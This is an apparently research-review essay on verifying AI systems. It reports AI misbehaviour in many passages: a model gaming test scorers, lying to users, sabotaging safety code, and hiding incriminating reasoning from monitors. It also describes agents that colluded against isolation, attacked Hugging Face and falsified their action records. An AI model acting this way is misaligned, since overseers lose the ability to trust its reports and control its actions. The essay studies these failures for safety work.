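OpenAI tried training GPT-5 Thinking with an additional reward for honesty. After the model answers, it receives a further instruction to write a "confession" that lists what the answer was supposed to achieve, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades the confession only for honesty, and that grade never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task without being caught can therefore keep its reward and earn more by admitting it.

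In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence even where the count was wrong, apparently to persuade the grader. Its confession stated that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess 4.4% of the time. That is a share of all cases, including those in which it followed its instructions, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke them. It would be 22% if the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, and about 7% if it broke them in 60%. OpenAI says that almost all the missed cases resulted from confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

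OpenAI also trained a model using a weak, easily fooled judge to reward both its answers and its confessions. During training, the weak judge scored the answers higher while a stronger judge scored them lower. The confessions, however, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI argues that this happened because telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy the judge.

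The main uncertainty is whether that stays true for more capable models. A short denial may be easy to produce and hard to disprove if the judge can't follow the work. OpenAI calls the results a proof of concept, based on relatively little compute and data. The separation between the two rewards could also weaken over time if developers use confessions to find bad behaviour and then train it away. The model would still not be penalised for any particular admission, but a tendency to confess would lead to more correction later.

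### Models that say what they don't believe

To measure honesty, researchers need to know what a model believes as well as what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares the answers a model gives under pressure with those it gives when asked neutrally. In a typical case, the model plays a campaign worker, and a voter asks whether the candidate broke a promise. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, and published MASK scores exist for few newer ones, according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*.

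Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested ways to make models more honest in five settings. One was based on MASK. In another, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave wrong answers to questions it could otherwise answer correctly, because the user had mentioned a harmful purpose. For the other three, they trained models to lie or hide something. One model obeyed instructions written in a secret code but denied knowing about them, another solved mathematics problems properly only when given a password, and the third denied having a hidden goal.

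The researchers used no labelled examples from these settings, since an overseer wouldn't have any either. On average, the models were honest 27% of the time. Training them on unrelated examples of honest answers raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The methods helped least with the model that had a hidden goal, which answered honestly 36% of the time after training on honest answers and 10% with prompting alone. It is also unclear how much that model knew about its own goal.

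They also tried to detect lies, scoring each method by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, where chance is 0.5. Asking the model whether its own statements were false scored 0.82, or 0.88 after honesty training. Probes for truth did badly in early tests in two settings, so the researchers stopped working on them. A more specialised method could still do well, since an internal feature related to correct multiple-choice answers detected every lie in one setting.

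Even a good detector may produce too many false alarms for routine monitoring. Most of these detectors flagged about 5% of ordinary responses. Wang and colleagues think this could be close to the true rate of dishonesty under their broad definition, which includes mistakes that the model can recognise. But if only one response in a thousand is seriously deceptive, a detector that flags 5% of responses and catches 90% of the serious deception will still be wrong about more than 98% of the responses it flags as seriously deceptive.

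*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) tried to improve lie detection with much more training data, collecting about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including flattery, pretended inability and false explanations. A detector based on Gemma 3 improved from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in its training data, but scored only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. It seems to have learned what lies look like in particular settings. For example, training on models that pretended they couldn't do one task helped it recognise models that pretended to be bad at chess, but not other kinds of lie.

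A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without special training. This is encouraging, but the detectors could read the conversation, which often contained the pressure or instruction that caused the lie. Models also did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves, which suggests they relied more on clues in the text than on any special access to their own beliefs. A model that lied for reasons of its own would leave fewer such clues.

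The same study found only a loose connection between model size and honesty. Qwen3-235B lied less often than a smaller Qwen model (20.1% against 23.8%), but gpt-oss-120B lied more often than gpt-oss-20B (41.7% against 25.6%).

Developers might also want to use a lie detector to penalise lies during training. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this can make a model more honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the conditions.

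### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour. The text can show how a model reached its answer, which a confession may not, but it may be incomplete. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and elsewhere called this kind of monitoring a valuable but "fragile" safeguard, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

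In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that monitoring written reasoning had become a weaker safeguard for its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. It could sometimes avoid detection when testers pushed it to. OpenAI stresses that the evidence comes largely from such tests and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign that Astra hides messages in seemingly unrelated text. Even so, OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

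Astra uses looped transformers, which can do more of their computation without writing it out. The safety experts quoted in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and extend the technique until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

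Confessions might partly make up for this loss. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, confessions still worked when the model answered without writing out any reasoning. However, we can't infer from those tests how a model that is better at avoiding monitors would behave.

### Validating a method without ground truth

All these methods are meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, but researchers can only score them on questions with known answers. A method that reports what a well-informed person would believe could pass every such test and then fail where people are mistaken. To rule this out, testers need cases where the truth differs from what the overseer would likely believe, and where someone knows the truth from another source. The blog posts are one example, because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Forecasts are another possibility, since their outcomes eventually become known.

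Testers can also give a model a secret and see whether a method recovers it. They then have to show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. A model trained to say that the sky is green might be lying, have come to believe it, or be repeating a phrase. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that existing models trained to lie often don't meet this requirement, which makes earlier lie detector results, good or bad, hard to interpret. According to a post about the study with the same title, the people who made these models usually checked only how the models behaved.

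Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm from the models' written reasoning. This is better evidence than behaviour alone, but it will be harder to obtain from models whose reasoning reveals less. The model that followed coded instructions provides another kind of evidence, since it must have understood them to follow them. Wang and colleagues point out that their honesty training contained no information about the test questions. If a model answers more of them correctly afterwards, it probably knew the answers already.

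Labelling remains a problem even in these artificial settings. When Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. Some of the supposed lies may have been random changes of answer. Others may have been explanations by a model with no access to the real cause of its choice. Someone who uses such labels to choose between detectors could select the one that best reproduces the labelling mistakes.

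Farquhar and colleagues' experiments suggest a check that needs no ground truth. A tester can add an irrelevant word or a confident opinion to a question and see whether the method's answer changes. If it does, the method tracks something other than knowledge. A stable answer is weaker evidence, because a human simulator might also ignore the irrelevant word.

An overseer can trust some reports much more than others. If a model reports that a particular function will corrupt data under heavy load, engineers can test the function under that load. If it reports that it knows of no flaws, they have no specific claim to test and must rely on the method's track record. Even if the method has recovered all of 300 planted secrets, the 3/n rule limits its miss rate to about 1% only for secrets of that kind, and secrets that a model has its own reasons to keep may be different.

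## Experiments that train models against a verifier

The error rates in the earlier sections are for verifiers that grade a model's work without changing the model. When a verifier's grades are used to train the model, false accepts that were too rare to matter in grading alone can become common.

Suppose one attempt in 10,000 by a coding model uses a trick that always passes the tests, and its honest attempts pass half the time. If a developer only uses the tests to filter the model's programs, about one in 5,000 accepted programs will use the trick. If the developer instead trains the model on the test results, and each round makes an approach more common in proportion to the reward it earns, the odds that an attempt uses the trick double every round. After 14 rounds, the trick accounts for 62% of attempts. If honest attempts passed 99% of the time, it would need more than 900 rounds to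 reach half of all attempts. Training therefore reinforces cheating most strongly on tasks the model can't yet do honestly.

### Where the true score starts to fall

Tracking this drift with human judgments would be very expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, optimised a language model against a proxy, and measured how the gold model's score changed.

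They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which says how far a model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For choosing the best of n samples, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score R follows

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects the initial gain and β the damage from exploiting the proxy, and both constants differ between the methods. Under both methods, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best of n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best of n, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

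With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best of n peaks at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion answers, so a developer who only selects among samples is unlikely to reach that point. Reinforcement learning needs a larger d for the same effect, but it can reach a large d with much less compute. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly doubles d.

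The best-of-n formula held up when Gao and colleagues extended it from 1,000 samples to 60,000. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, only had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given KL distance. They warn that the penalty result may depend on their training settings. Their experiment also can't capture the errors people make when labeling answers, because the gold model defines what is correct.

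### When noisy rewards are harmless

Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer. Random errors alone would not produce the fall. If a proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for high noise, but it still raises the true score. If the true score and the noise have equal variance, the true score rises half as fast as the proxy.

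Suppose a verifier only accepts or rejects answers, and its true-accept rate t and false-accept rate f are the same for every answer. A correct answer then earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, so training still pushes toward correct answers, but with the signal scaled down by a factor of t − f. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two corrections. The first removes the distortion by replacing each reward R with (R − f)/(t − f), the same correction that testers use for judge-based estimates. The second adjusts the training updates and needs only the rate of false rejections. On competition mathematics, both methods beat uncorrected training and came close to training with error-free rewards.

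*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so training probably brought out methods that Qwen had already learned. Three of the four models that Cai and colleagues trained are Qwen models or derived from one, so some of their tolerance for noise may also come from methods Qwen had already learned.

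A verifier's errors become systematic when the model being trained can influence them. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language-model verifiers accepted between 35% and 67% of wrong answers that began with a promise to solve the problem step by step. Suppose a model solves 30% of its problems, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.34. If adding the opening phrase to every answer makes the verifier accept 60% of wrong answers, the average reward rises to 0.69. Without the phrase, learning to solve 70% of the problems would raise it only to 0.66. Correcting for the average error rate doesn't remove this incentive, though the two methods remained effective in tests with some less regular kinds of noise.

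False rejections can be systematic too. In one mathematics dataset, 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct. Some checkers reject correct answers because they don't recognise an equivalent expression or an unusual format. Training against such a checker teaches the model to use the expected format, which is usually less harmful than teaching it to get wrong answers accepted.

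### Training that made people worse judges

People's errors are often systematic, so RLHF might make a model's mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. People judged the outputs before and after training. Thirty-five readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

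Nobody trained or prompted the models to mislead anyone. For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and another imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, programs earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. The false-accept rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

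| Task and reward | Change in approval | Human error rate, before and after | False-accept rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Training barely changed the models' correctness. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which left evaluators relying on their own tests. One of its faulty programs passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but every test the evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

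However, the reading experiment has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. The generator usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward models couldn't recognise it, so persuasion was almost the only way to earn more reward.

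Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer generator that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again withheld part of the story but kept the newer generator, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the programming experiment. That experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

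Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly this experiment shows it. The programming result is probably more reliable, since most of the descriptions were complete. The reading result is informative about tasks that the model can't do and the verifier lacks the evidence to check, but not very informative about RLHF when a model can earn the reward by being right.

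### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to cheat on one task may also behave worse elsewhere. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). The researchers taught a model about possible hacks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. In one hack, the program exits with a success code before the tests can fail, so the system records a pass.

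As the model learned to hack, it also began to reason about concealing its goals and to cooperate with malicious users. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The researchers had not trained it to do any of these things. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested it only in chat would have missed this.

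Three remedies worked: preventing the hacks, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this setting. With inoculation, the model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, probably because the model no longer learned to associate hacking with defying its developers. Inoculation doesn't repair the verifier, and the model still learns to write programs that don't solve the task. Penalising visible signs of cheating can be worse than ignoring them, because the model may learn to hide them and keep cheating.

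The study shows that the harm from a false accept can extend beyond the task on which the verifier made the mistake. The researchers deliberately made hacking likely, so the results can't show how often it arises in ordinary training.

### Training the verifier as well

If the generator keeps producing new kinds of flawed work that a fixed verifier accepts, developers can retrain the verifier on the generator's latest work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Experts first scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the researchers rewarded a verifier for predicting those scores.

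That reward also had a loophole, because a verifier could predict that a proof was flawed and then invent the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Rewarding the verifier for passing this check raised the average quality of its reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. The meta-verifier supplied those quality ratings, so they are weaker evidence than expert ratings would be.

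The generator writes a proof and then grades it. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment, which depends on whether it agrees with the verifier and whether the flaws it reports are real. Suppose the generator detects a fundamental flaw in its proof. If the verifier also detects the flaw, reporting it earns 0.24 and claiming a perfect proof earns 0. If the verifier misses it and gives full marks, reporting it earns 0.76 and claiming a perfect proof earns 1. Reporting the flaw therefore earns more on average only if the verifier is more likely than not to catch it. OpenAI's confessions method avoids this trade-off by grading honesty separately.

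As the generator improved, its errors became harder for experts to label, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every reported flaw several times and keeps those that a majority of its checks confirm.
3. If enough analyses with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score. If no flaw survives, it counts as correct. Unclear cases go to experts or are thrown out.

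In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced all human labels. It can turn a weak ability to find flaws into a strong one. If a single analysis has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. But if the verifier never detects some kind of flaw, the process labels proofs with that flaw as correct and trains the next verifier to accept them.

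Experts who graded the final model's best proofs gave it full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These scores are good evidence that training improved the proofs themselves, because the graders weren't part of the training. A comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on other problems is less convincing, because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs and the model had trained to satisfy earlier versions of it. The results also don't show how much of the performance came from retraining the verifier and how much came from the large amount of compute used to search for proofs.

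Another way to reduce false accepts is to supervise individual reasoning steps. A model rewarded only for its final answer can earn full reward even when its reasoning contains two errors that cancel out. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one reward model on human labels for each step and another on final answers. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the step-trained model picked a correct one for 78% of MATH problems and the answer-trained model for 72%. They used the reward models only to select solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable step-by-step rewards remain when a generator trains against them. The method also requires people who can judge whether each step is correct.

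### Rewards from a checklist

Many tasks have no answer key or proof to check answers against. For these, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are checklists of criteria that a language-model judge marks as met or not. A rubric for medical advice might require an answer to name the warning signs and mention drug interactions.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric-based reward can go wrong. The training judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, such as accepting "ask your pharmacist" as a discussion of drug interactions. Or the answer may meet every criterion and still be worse overall, for instance because it buries the warning signs in pages of text. A stronger judge can fix only the first problem. To detect both, the paper compares the training judge with three frontier judges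 from different model families, though these may share some errors.

*Chasing the Tail* traces overoptimisation to the top of the score range, where a reward may fail to distinguish excellent answers from very good ones. Training moves the generator into that range, but the original model produces few answers there. The paper therefore uses answers from other sources, such as stronger models, to write rubrics that distinguish between very good answers. It finds that this substantially reduces overoptimisation.

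In September 2026, Scale Labs, the research group of the data company Scale AI, proposed "rubric dropout", which leaves out some of a rubric's criteria at random during training. The group reports that this reduces reward hacking with almost no overhead. If the reward is a simple average over the criteria, leaving some out at random doesn't change an answer's expected reward, so the generator can still gain reward from a criterion that the judge always misgrades. The method probably helps by making it harder for the generator to overfit to one checklist. It can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot.

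### Whether more training compute makes a model safer

The effect of more compute depends on how the developer uses it. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, training the generator for longer against a fixed reward model raised the gold score to a peak and then lowered it. A larger generator didn't prevent this decline. The generator with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence and showed almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The experiments covered only these two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate a reward model.

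As the reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β fell smoothly, so the gold score could rise further before declining. More labels also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to it.

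Even new evidence has sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse an idealised case in which the qualities of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve. A dataset of M comparisons can mention at most 2M answers and reveals nothing about the others, so no method can do better than picking the best of those 2M. They prove that the gain in true quality is at most

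σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 38%. The formula also implies that a developer should let K grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

Real reward models do generalise to answers they haven't seen, so the formula could easily have failed. Aouad and colleagues tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score rose almost exactly in line with the square root of log M, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a generator, which might find worse exploits.

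Developers can also collect new labels on the generator's latest answers and retrain the reward model during the run. Gao and colleagues extend their formula to predict that dividing a run into k such stages adds βd log k to the final score. This would move the peak k times as far out and make it k times as high, although they note that the formula must break down when the stages become very short. The prediction assumes that α and β stay constant, which requires the labels to be as reliable at the end of the run as at the beginning. If the later answers are harder for people to judge, the new labels will contain more of the errors that the generator has learned to exploit. Replacing people with another model removes the shortage of labels, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cautions that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends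 less on independent evidence.

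## Audits, benchmarks and incidents in practice

Researchers can count a verifier's mistakes in a controlled experiment because they know the right answers. In practice, people may rely on a verifier for months before they find out what it gets wrong. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues mentioned earlier, was a standard measure of coding ability from August 2024. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing its tests.

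### Tests that reject correct programs

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of an issue and the code from before people fixed it. Hidden tests, mostly written to go with the human fix, then check the model's solution. These tests sometimes require details that the description omits. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of tests that import a function called "get_annotation". The description never mentions that name, so a solution that fixes the issue but names the function differently fails.

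OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 problems, or 59.4%. In 49 of these, the tests enforced particular implementation details. In 26, they checked for features missing from the description, and the remaining 7 had other flaws.

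The share of flawed problems among all 500 is probably much lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, and a model can fail because a test rejects correct programs. The 82 flawed problems are at least 16% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Tests that reject correct programs are probably rarer among those 362, since o3 passed them consistently. Tests that accept wrong programs could be more common there, but an audit of failures is a poor way to find them.

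Flaws like these distort scores more as models improve. If all 82 problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. That limit would hardly affect a model scoring 40%, but the best model at the time scored 80.9%, so most of its failures would have come from bad tests.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for certain problems. A model that passes a test that rejects most correct programs may therefore have already seen the answer.

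OpenAI recommended that developers switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro, then audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of the flagged tasks broken, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken. These are 27% and 34% of all public tasks, and they could be underestimates because the reviewers looked only at flagged tasks. The comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16%, so SWE-bench Pro may have been worse, although the two audits looked for flaws in different ways.

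The second audit also looked for tests that check too little and can accept an incomplete fix. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Other flaws affected 23–25% of tasks, depending on whose count is used. If nobody could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be 75–77%, but the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them by guessing unstated requirements or getting the answer some other way. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

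Answer keys written by experts can contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a program compares each model's answer with the stored one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the research organisation corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more in June 2026. Together, these make up 42% of the whole benchmark, rather than of a subset chosen because models had failed them. The total doesn't show how many of the errors changed a model's score. OpenAI notes that better models have made flaws in benchmarks easier to find, so some of the recent rise in reported flaws may reflect better checking.

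### A result that depends on how cheating counts

When a model cheats, even on a good test, evaluators must decide how to handle it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

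| How METR counted detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | – |

More runs would narrow the uncertainty intervals, but they wouldn't settle how to count runs in which the model cheats. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times, cheating in 60 runs, solving the task honestly in 20 and failing honestly in 20. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With 10,000 runs in the same proportions, these figures would not change.

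The 20% figure estimates how often the model will do the task as instructed. To find out what the model could do if it had no way to cheat, an evaluator would have to block the exploit and run the task again. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated would give the same answer only if, without cheating, it would have done as well in those runs as in the others, which is probably false if it tends to cheat on tasks it can't solve. All three figures also depend on detecting the cheating, because each counts an undetected cheat as an honest success.

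METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, and based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but METR relied more on OpenAI's measurements than independent evaluators normally do.

### What one incident can show

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve hidden data from a program by exploiting a specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the specified way. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the scorer.

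METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They expected it to check their transcripts for how they had obtained the hidden data, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents already had a way to work out the data, and using it would probably have earned them a pass.

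The agents cheated despite believing in a stricter verifier, and this belief gave them a reason to falsify the evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR reviewed contain false records of an agent's actions. All the cases METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A search for attempts to alert a person to what was happening found three to six agents that briefly considered it and none that did.

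A single incident is enough to refute a general claim. This one showed that the agents could communicate, so any safety argument that assumed they couldn't would have failed, however many earlier runs had passed without a message. The incident also revealed a combination of conditions that few people would have thought to test, including impossible tasks and shared software infrastructure.

The incident is much weaker evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, and the count of 700 attackers can't be used to estimate a failure rate for agents in ordinary use. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards for the cybersecurity tests. METR's transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had found the message board, and its agreement with OpenAI did not cover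 whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

### Using AI agents to read the logs

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them, search for particular kinds of behaviour and write reports. The work used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. By the last visit, the team could process 400 million tokens per minute, ten times its original limit. METR says a similar investigation in the same time would have been completely infeasible without AI.

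The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made several kinds of error:

- One missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the team didn't notice for some time.
- Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- A search for false records missed those made by the agent that had set up the message board.
- One described how an agent had submitted a malicious code change under an innocent description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first may have overstated how concerning it was.

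The last error is the hardest to fix by adding another reviewer, because both reviewers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Both reviewers were also copies of a model that had taken part in the attack, where it made up about 5% of the agents involved. METR saw no specific sign that its analysis agents had lied, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had.

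The team's most useful check was for missing evidence. On the second visit, it had about 285 transcripts and wanted to know how much of the attack they covered. It took a random sample of messages, including 15 about the attack, and had an agent look for the transcript each message came from. The agent found transcripts for three of the 15. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found transcripts for six, so the agent had missed at least half of the matches. A larger sample suggested that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

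OpenAI then supplied a broader set of about 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping the first. The team repeated the check on 100 random messages, and this time an agent traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and linked six more to a likely author. METR concluded that the agents in its data produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. One miss in 100 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 4.7%, so the sample alone only just supports that conclusion.

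This check works well because each match is a specific claim that people can look up, and because the sample was random. But it only tests whether the data are nearly complete, not whether the agents interpreted them correctly. To check the interpretations, the team read selected passages and messages itself. The passages were hard to understand without a lot of context, and the analysis agents had chosen most of them.

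### How often AI auditors miss misbehaviour

Measuring this kind of error requires logs that people have labelled. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, used a METR collection of transcripts in which human reviewers had marked misbehaviour. They gave the transcripts to five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and compared the models' verdicts with the human labels. They also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused the task under the original instructions.

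The best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities, when the threshold was set to falsely flag 5% of acceptable transcripts. Every auditor caught a case in which OpenAI's o3 altered the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and said so in its written reasoning. In most of the sandbagging examples, researchers had told the model to fail and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. A model with its own motive for sandbagging might leave different clues.

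Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors aren't suitable where catching nearly every case is very important, because catching more cases also brings more false alarms. They consider the auditors extremely useful for estimating how often misbehaviour occurs. That seems right when misbehaviour is common, but much less so when it is rare.

When failures are rare, the correction for judge errors described earlier works only if the false-alarm rate is known very precisely. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of sandbagging and wrongly flags 6% of other transcripts, but the correction uses 5%. If 10% of transcripts contain sandbagging, the corrected estimate is close, at 11.2%. If only one in a thousand does, the estimate is 1.4%, fourteen times the true rate. An investigator looking for rare and serious misbehaviour would have to check the flagged transcripts by hand.

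### Review at a company that doubled its output

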